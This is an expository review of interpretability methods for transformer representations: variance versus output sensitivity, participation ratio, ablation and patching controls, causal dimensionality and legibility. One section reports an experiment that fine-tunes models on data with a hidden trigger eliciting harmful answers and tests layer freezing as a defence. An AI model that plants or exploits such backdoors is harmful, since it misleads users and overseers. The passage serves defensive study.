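Suppose a state varies along two unrelated directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along x and 0.5 along y. The next token is one of two candidates, and the difference between their scores is s = 0.02x + 4y.

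| Direction | Variance | Share of the variance | Change in s per unit | Typical contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 99.75% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.25 | 0.25% | 4 | 2 |

The participation ratio (PR) of this cloud is 1.005 because almost all of its variance lies along x. But y produces 99% of the variance in s, so in most cases y determines which token scores highest. A direction's contribution to the output's variance is its own variance times the square of the output's sensitivity to it, and the covariance spectrum contains only the first of these factors.

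*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured sensitivity by adding vectors of equal length, 5% of a typical state's norm, to the states at one layer. Vectors along eight random directions changed the predicted distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.56, compared with 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. In models with final-layer participation ratios of 113, 23 and 31, however, the directions with the most variance roughly coincided with those that mattered most to the output.

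*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested how much of the variance a model needs. In GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441, so the model predicted text about as badly as if it were guessing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. The model clearly needed the remaining 5% of the variance to predict text well.

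The paper's explanation is less convincing. It defines importance as variance times sensitivity, reports that sensitivity was about equal in all 768 dimensions, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But the variance is concentrated, so if sensitivity is about equal everywhere, importance must be concentrated too. Massive activations could explain the result instead, since a few tokens would supply most of the variance while the predictions at all other tokens depended on the remaining directions.

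### Removing a direction

To remove the variation along a unit vector u, a researcher replaces each state h with

h′ = h − (u·(h − m))u,

where m is the mean state, and runs the remaining layers on h′. Keeping the mean is important because later layers may need it as a constant, as they do with massive activations. The average squared length of the change is then the variance along u.

A random direction is usually too weak a control for removing a direction u. In a stream of width 4,096, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the variance. If u holds 5%, removing it makes a change about 205 times as large in squared length, so it should do more damage even if u has no special role. The control should be a random direction with the same variance as u. One can build it by mixing principal directions with random weights and keeping the mixtures that have the right variance and are at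 right angles to u.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) removed a direction fitted to "energy" labels of texts and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. The 500 random directions were a weak control because they held much less of the variance. They averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%, while the fitted direction held 1.63% to 4.82%, depending on the representation. A direction fitted to shuffled labels was a better control, and removing it changed little. But the study measured the damage to a probe that predicts the labels from the activations, so even a perfect control would not show that the model itself uses the direction.

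Models can also compensate for a removal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed increasingly large sets of the feed-forward units and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction. In 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing a smaller set changed the prediction and removing a larger set restored it. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

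The opposite test, keeping a small set and removing everything else, takes the model much further from its normal states. As Oskin kept larger and larger sets in Llama-3.2-1B, the prediction stayed the same in 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of cases. GPT-2's perplexity of 3,441 also comes from this kind of test. It shows that eight directions are not enough, but it doesn't measure how much each of the others matters.

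### Replacing activations with those of the matched input

With matched pairs, researchers can test whether a layer's state carries the difference that changes the answer. They run both inputs, replace the state at one layer and token in the first run with the state from the second, and let the first run continue. If s₁ and s₂ are the normal scores for the two inputs and s′ is the score after the replacement, the transferred share is

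(s′ − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

If the scores are 3 and −1 and the replacement gives 0, it has transferred 75% of the difference.

The choice of which tokens' states to replace can make this test trivial. Replacing the states of all tokens after any layer transfers 100%, because the later layers then receive exactly what the second input would have given them. In the Phi-2 sentences of the previous section, replacing the state of the final noun and reading the output there also transfers 100% at every layer from the embedding onwards, because everything before the noun is identical in both versions.

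Replacing only the layer's update, f(l), avoids this and tests what the layer itself adds. The control is the same replacement between two inputs that differ in a word but not in the property under study, such as two plausible sentences with different nouns.

A narrower version replaces the activation only along selected directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) identified gender-sensitive directions in the matrices through which attention heads write to the residual stream. It then replaced the activations along them with their average on inputs of the opposite gender, and measured how the pronoun scores changed. Using an average from real inputs keeps the new value within the model's normal range. A suitable control would be an equally large swap along directions that don't respond to gender.

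### Turning attention's values towards the read-out

Rotating vectors changes their direction but not their length, so it tests whether direction matters. The control is a random rotation by the same angle. Oskin used this design in his August 2026 study of 12-layer models. In the trained models, attention's output was nearly at right angles to the read-out directions in every layer. Each attention head computes a vector for every token, called its value, and averages these vectors over tokens. Oskin rotated the values towards the read-out directions by a small angle and measured how much the prediction error rose.

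| Rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation | The same without averaging over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times | 1.14 times |

These are averages over five models, each tested against four random rotations. The ratios varied from 38 to 82 at 10° and from 71 to 107 at 20°. In the last column, each token kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average over tokens.

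Oskin proposes that values on the read-out directions act as votes for particular next tokens. Averaging them across positions would mix those votes and blur the prediction, while values at right angles to the read-out can be mixed without blurring it. He notes that this explanation is an inference from the experiment. It also covers only attention, since the feed-forward sublayers write just as far from the read-out in the early layers without mixing any tokens.

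A ratio can be large just because the random rotation does almost no damage. At 40°, where the random rotation is also harmful, the ratio falls to 16. The control without averaging also needs its own baseline, because if removing the averaging already disrupts the model, a further small rotation may make little difference in any direction. Still, the differences of tenfold or more between matched rotations are good evidence that the orientation of the values matters, and norms and the PR don't capture orientation.

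### Training every layer to be readable

Oskin also intervened during training, with a penalty that pushed the state after every layer towards the read-out. In one version, each layer had to give the same next-token probabilities as the final layer. Strengthening this penalty made the models steadily worse, raising perplexity from 19 to 28.

A second version, the one mentioned earlier, constrained only the angle between each layer's decoded scores and the final scores. It lowered the PR but kept quality within the normal range on perplexity, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and BLiMP (preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair). The table below compares these models with ordinary ones and with models in which Oskin inserted a fixed rotation, either sparse or dense, halfway through the network. The sparse rotation turns coordinates in pairs, and the dense one mixes all of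 them.

| Training | Usable runs | PR, layers 0–6 | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 19.2 | 0.266 |
| Every layer readable | 6 of 15 | 14 | 19.5 | 0.258 |
| Sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 | 19.2 | 0.260 |
| Dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 | 19.3 | 0.257 |

BLiMP accuracy averaged about 0.80 in all four groups. These averages include only usable runs, so "no loss of quality" applies only to those runs.

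The PR may detect a change that the benchmarks miss. In the readable models, the feed-forward sublayers contributed +9,103 to the predicted token's score and attention contributed −8,113, so the prediction depended on the small remainder. In ordinary models, the feed-forward contribution was +255 and attention added almost nothing. A 1% error in the feed-forward total would therefore change the combined contribution by about 9% in the readable models but only about 1% in ordinary ones. This could make the readable models fragile under pruning, low-precision arithmetic or further training. Oskin also leaves open whether the lost directions would matter in larger models or on other tasks.

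The other interpretation is that the PR can change without consequence. Comparing the two rotations supports this, since one group of models had nearly twice the PR of the other but the same quality. Oskin concludes from this that the PR does not measure capability here.

The second reading has more evidence for now. The contributions to the predicted token revealed the cancellation in the readable models, which a PR of 14 alone would not have done. Testing the first reading would require a task on which models with a low PR do worse, with other differences between the models held constant.

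### Removing principal components at a change point

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, both searched for jumps in the representations and ran interventions. They averaged the CKA of last-token states between each layer and its neighbours, and called the layers with the lowest averages change points. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the clearest change came between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset.

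They then fine-tuned five chat or instruction models on five datasets. To find the layers that fine-tuning had affected most, they put small groups of original layers back into each fine-tuned model and measured how much the test loss rose. Replacing the layers with the lowest CKA tended to raise the loss most, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97. In the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, without chat training, the correlations ranged only from −0.31 to +0.15. A change point therefore isn't a reliable sign of a critical layer in every model, even within one architecture.

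To see what the change involved, Liu and colleagues removed principal components at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while it answered multiple-choice science questions:

- Without the first component, the model mostly changed its format, for example by dropping an introductory phrase. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of responses.
- Without the first three, it began to assess each option in turn instead of summarising its reasons into a conclusion.
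- Without the first ten, little more changed.

They infer that the second and third components help to turn reasons into conclusions. In a case study that served as a limited control, the same removal at other layers, such as 6 and 20, did not affect the final answers. But the top three components may hold a different share of the variance at those layers, so the removals may have differed in size. The main experiment also doesn't compare removing these components with removing random directions of equal variance at layer 12, which would show whether the components' content matters or only the size of the change. Layer 4 would have been an informative comparison, since the top three components changed sharply there too.

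The training interventions have a better control. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with a hidden trigger that makes them give harmful answers, while freezing either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest. The values below are the shares of responses that GPT-4 rated maximally harmful.

| Model | No layers frozen | Five highest-CKA layers frozen | Five lowest-CKA layers frozen |
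|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the change-point layers worked better in all three models. When Liu and colleagues trained only five layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ordinary data, the change-point layers also learned faster, so freezing them may reduce harmful learning because it slows learning of any kind. These experiments show that the layers matter for fine-tuning, but not which information they represent or whether the original model depends on them more than on other layers.

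### Causal dimensionality

The PR counts directions along which activations vary. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, propose counting the directions to which the output responds. For an input x, let J(x) be the Jacobian of the final scores with respect to the state at one layer. Causal dimensionality is the entropy effective rank of

Σ = average over inputs of J(x)ᵀJ(x).

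This matrix has the same role as the covariance matrix C in the variance-based counts. In the example with x and y, the Jacobian is (0.02, 4), so Σ has a single non-zero eigenvalue and the causal dimensionality is 1. The PR is also about 1, but it counts x, while the causal dimensionality counts a direction that is almost exactly y.

Calculating Σ exactly is expensive, so Sarkar and Deka estimate the count indirectly. They use sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes and take the following steps at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

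1. Score each feature by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and average the absolute values over inputs. This approximates the effect of changing the feature.
2. Set a threshold so that the top 2% of features in a dictionary of 16,384 count as causal, which gives 328.
3. Apply the same threshold to dictionaries of up to 1,048,576 features.
4. Fit a curve that levels off as the dictionary grows, and take its limit as the causal dimensionality.

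Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the number of features that ever became active grew 15.6-fold, but the number of causal features grew only 4.35-fold, to 1,427. The fitted limit was about 1,990, or 86% of the model's width of 2,304. The participation ratio of the feature scores was about 280.

The estimate of 1,990 is very uncertain. Its two 95% confidence intervals, 0 to 4,225 and 545 to 5,130, both extend beyond the highest possible value of 2,304. The curve is based on four dictionary sizes, and the count was still rising at the largest, from 763 to 1,427 with the last doubling. The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold ten times lower, the number of causal features grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the number of active features. The researchers report that the result failed a robustness criterion they had set in advance.

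It is also unclear whether the method estimates the quantity in the definition. Several features can share one direction, and an earlier set of dictionaries gave 28,801 causal features, far more than the number of dimensions in the stream. In an artificial model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them. The feature scores also include how active a feature is, while Σ depends only on the output's sensitivity. In the example, the score would be higher for y because it combines both factors. This is arguably more useful than sensitivity alone, but it differs from the definition.

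Sarkar and Deka describe causal dimensionality as constant across eight layers, but their method doesn't test this because it resets the threshold to the top 2% at each layer, which gives 328 features everywhere. The identical count for Gemma-2-9B has the same cause. The threshold itself falls by a factor of 20 from layer 1 to layer 23. A single feature therefore has a smaller estimated effect in later layers, and fewer would count as causal there under a fixed threshold.

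The Jacobian count in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* changes with depth, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was far lower at the first layer than at the last. In Gemma 4 E4B, a small change at the first layer reached the final state along only 5.9 effective directions. This figure is hard to compare with the 1,990 for Gemma-2-2B because the models, layers and estimators all differ. Averaging over inputs could also contribute to the difference. If each of 100 texts had one sensitive direction, and these directions were orthogonal and equally strong, each text would have a count of 1, but the effective rank of Σ would be 100.

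Sarkar and Deka's estimates are much higher than most variance-based counts, which are often in the tens and can be close to 1 in the middle layers. Activations may vary mainly along a few directions while the output would respond to changes along many more. One could count the directions along which activations vary and the output is sensitive by using the eigenvalues of C^(1/2) Σ C^(1/2), which weight the output's sensitivity by the activations' variance. In the example, this matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 4.04, which is the variance of s.

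### Collapsed models can look easier to interpret

Oskin's September 2026 paper also warns about judging a model by its internal measurements. He trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, and three didn't reach normal quality. He then tested how well a feed-forward unit's weights identify the eight input tokens that drive it most strongly.

| | Five good runs | Three failed runs |
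|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0–19.7 | 21.6–39.5 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 0.25–0.27 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Inputs identified from the weights | 34–38% | 41–49% |
| PR of the early layers | 98–107 | 30–46 |

The failed models scored as more legible. When activations collapse onto a few directions, many units respond to the same inputs, which makes those inputs easier to identify but less informative about any one unit. Another score measured how strongly a unit's response was concentrated on one name. A nearly one-dimensional model scored highest in the study on this measure, but 1,536 units in that model shared only nine distinct names. A legibility score should therefore be reported with a count of distinct names.

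Oskin separated good runs from failed ones by quality before calculating legibility, to avoid selecting the collapsed models. Other studies can do the same by fixing their exclusion rule in advance and reporting perplexity and a task score alongside the geometric measurements, including for the runs they exclude.

The PR can't replace those quality measures. It was low in all three failed runs here, but also in the models that Oskin had trained to be readable, whose quality was normal. Its absolute values also aren't comparable between his two papers. Ordinary models with the same architecture and almost the same perplexities have an average PR of 24 over layers 0 to 6 in the August paper, but around 100 over layers 0 to 4 in the September one. The calculations probably differ slightly, so a cutoff for collapse taken from one paper would misclassify models in the other.
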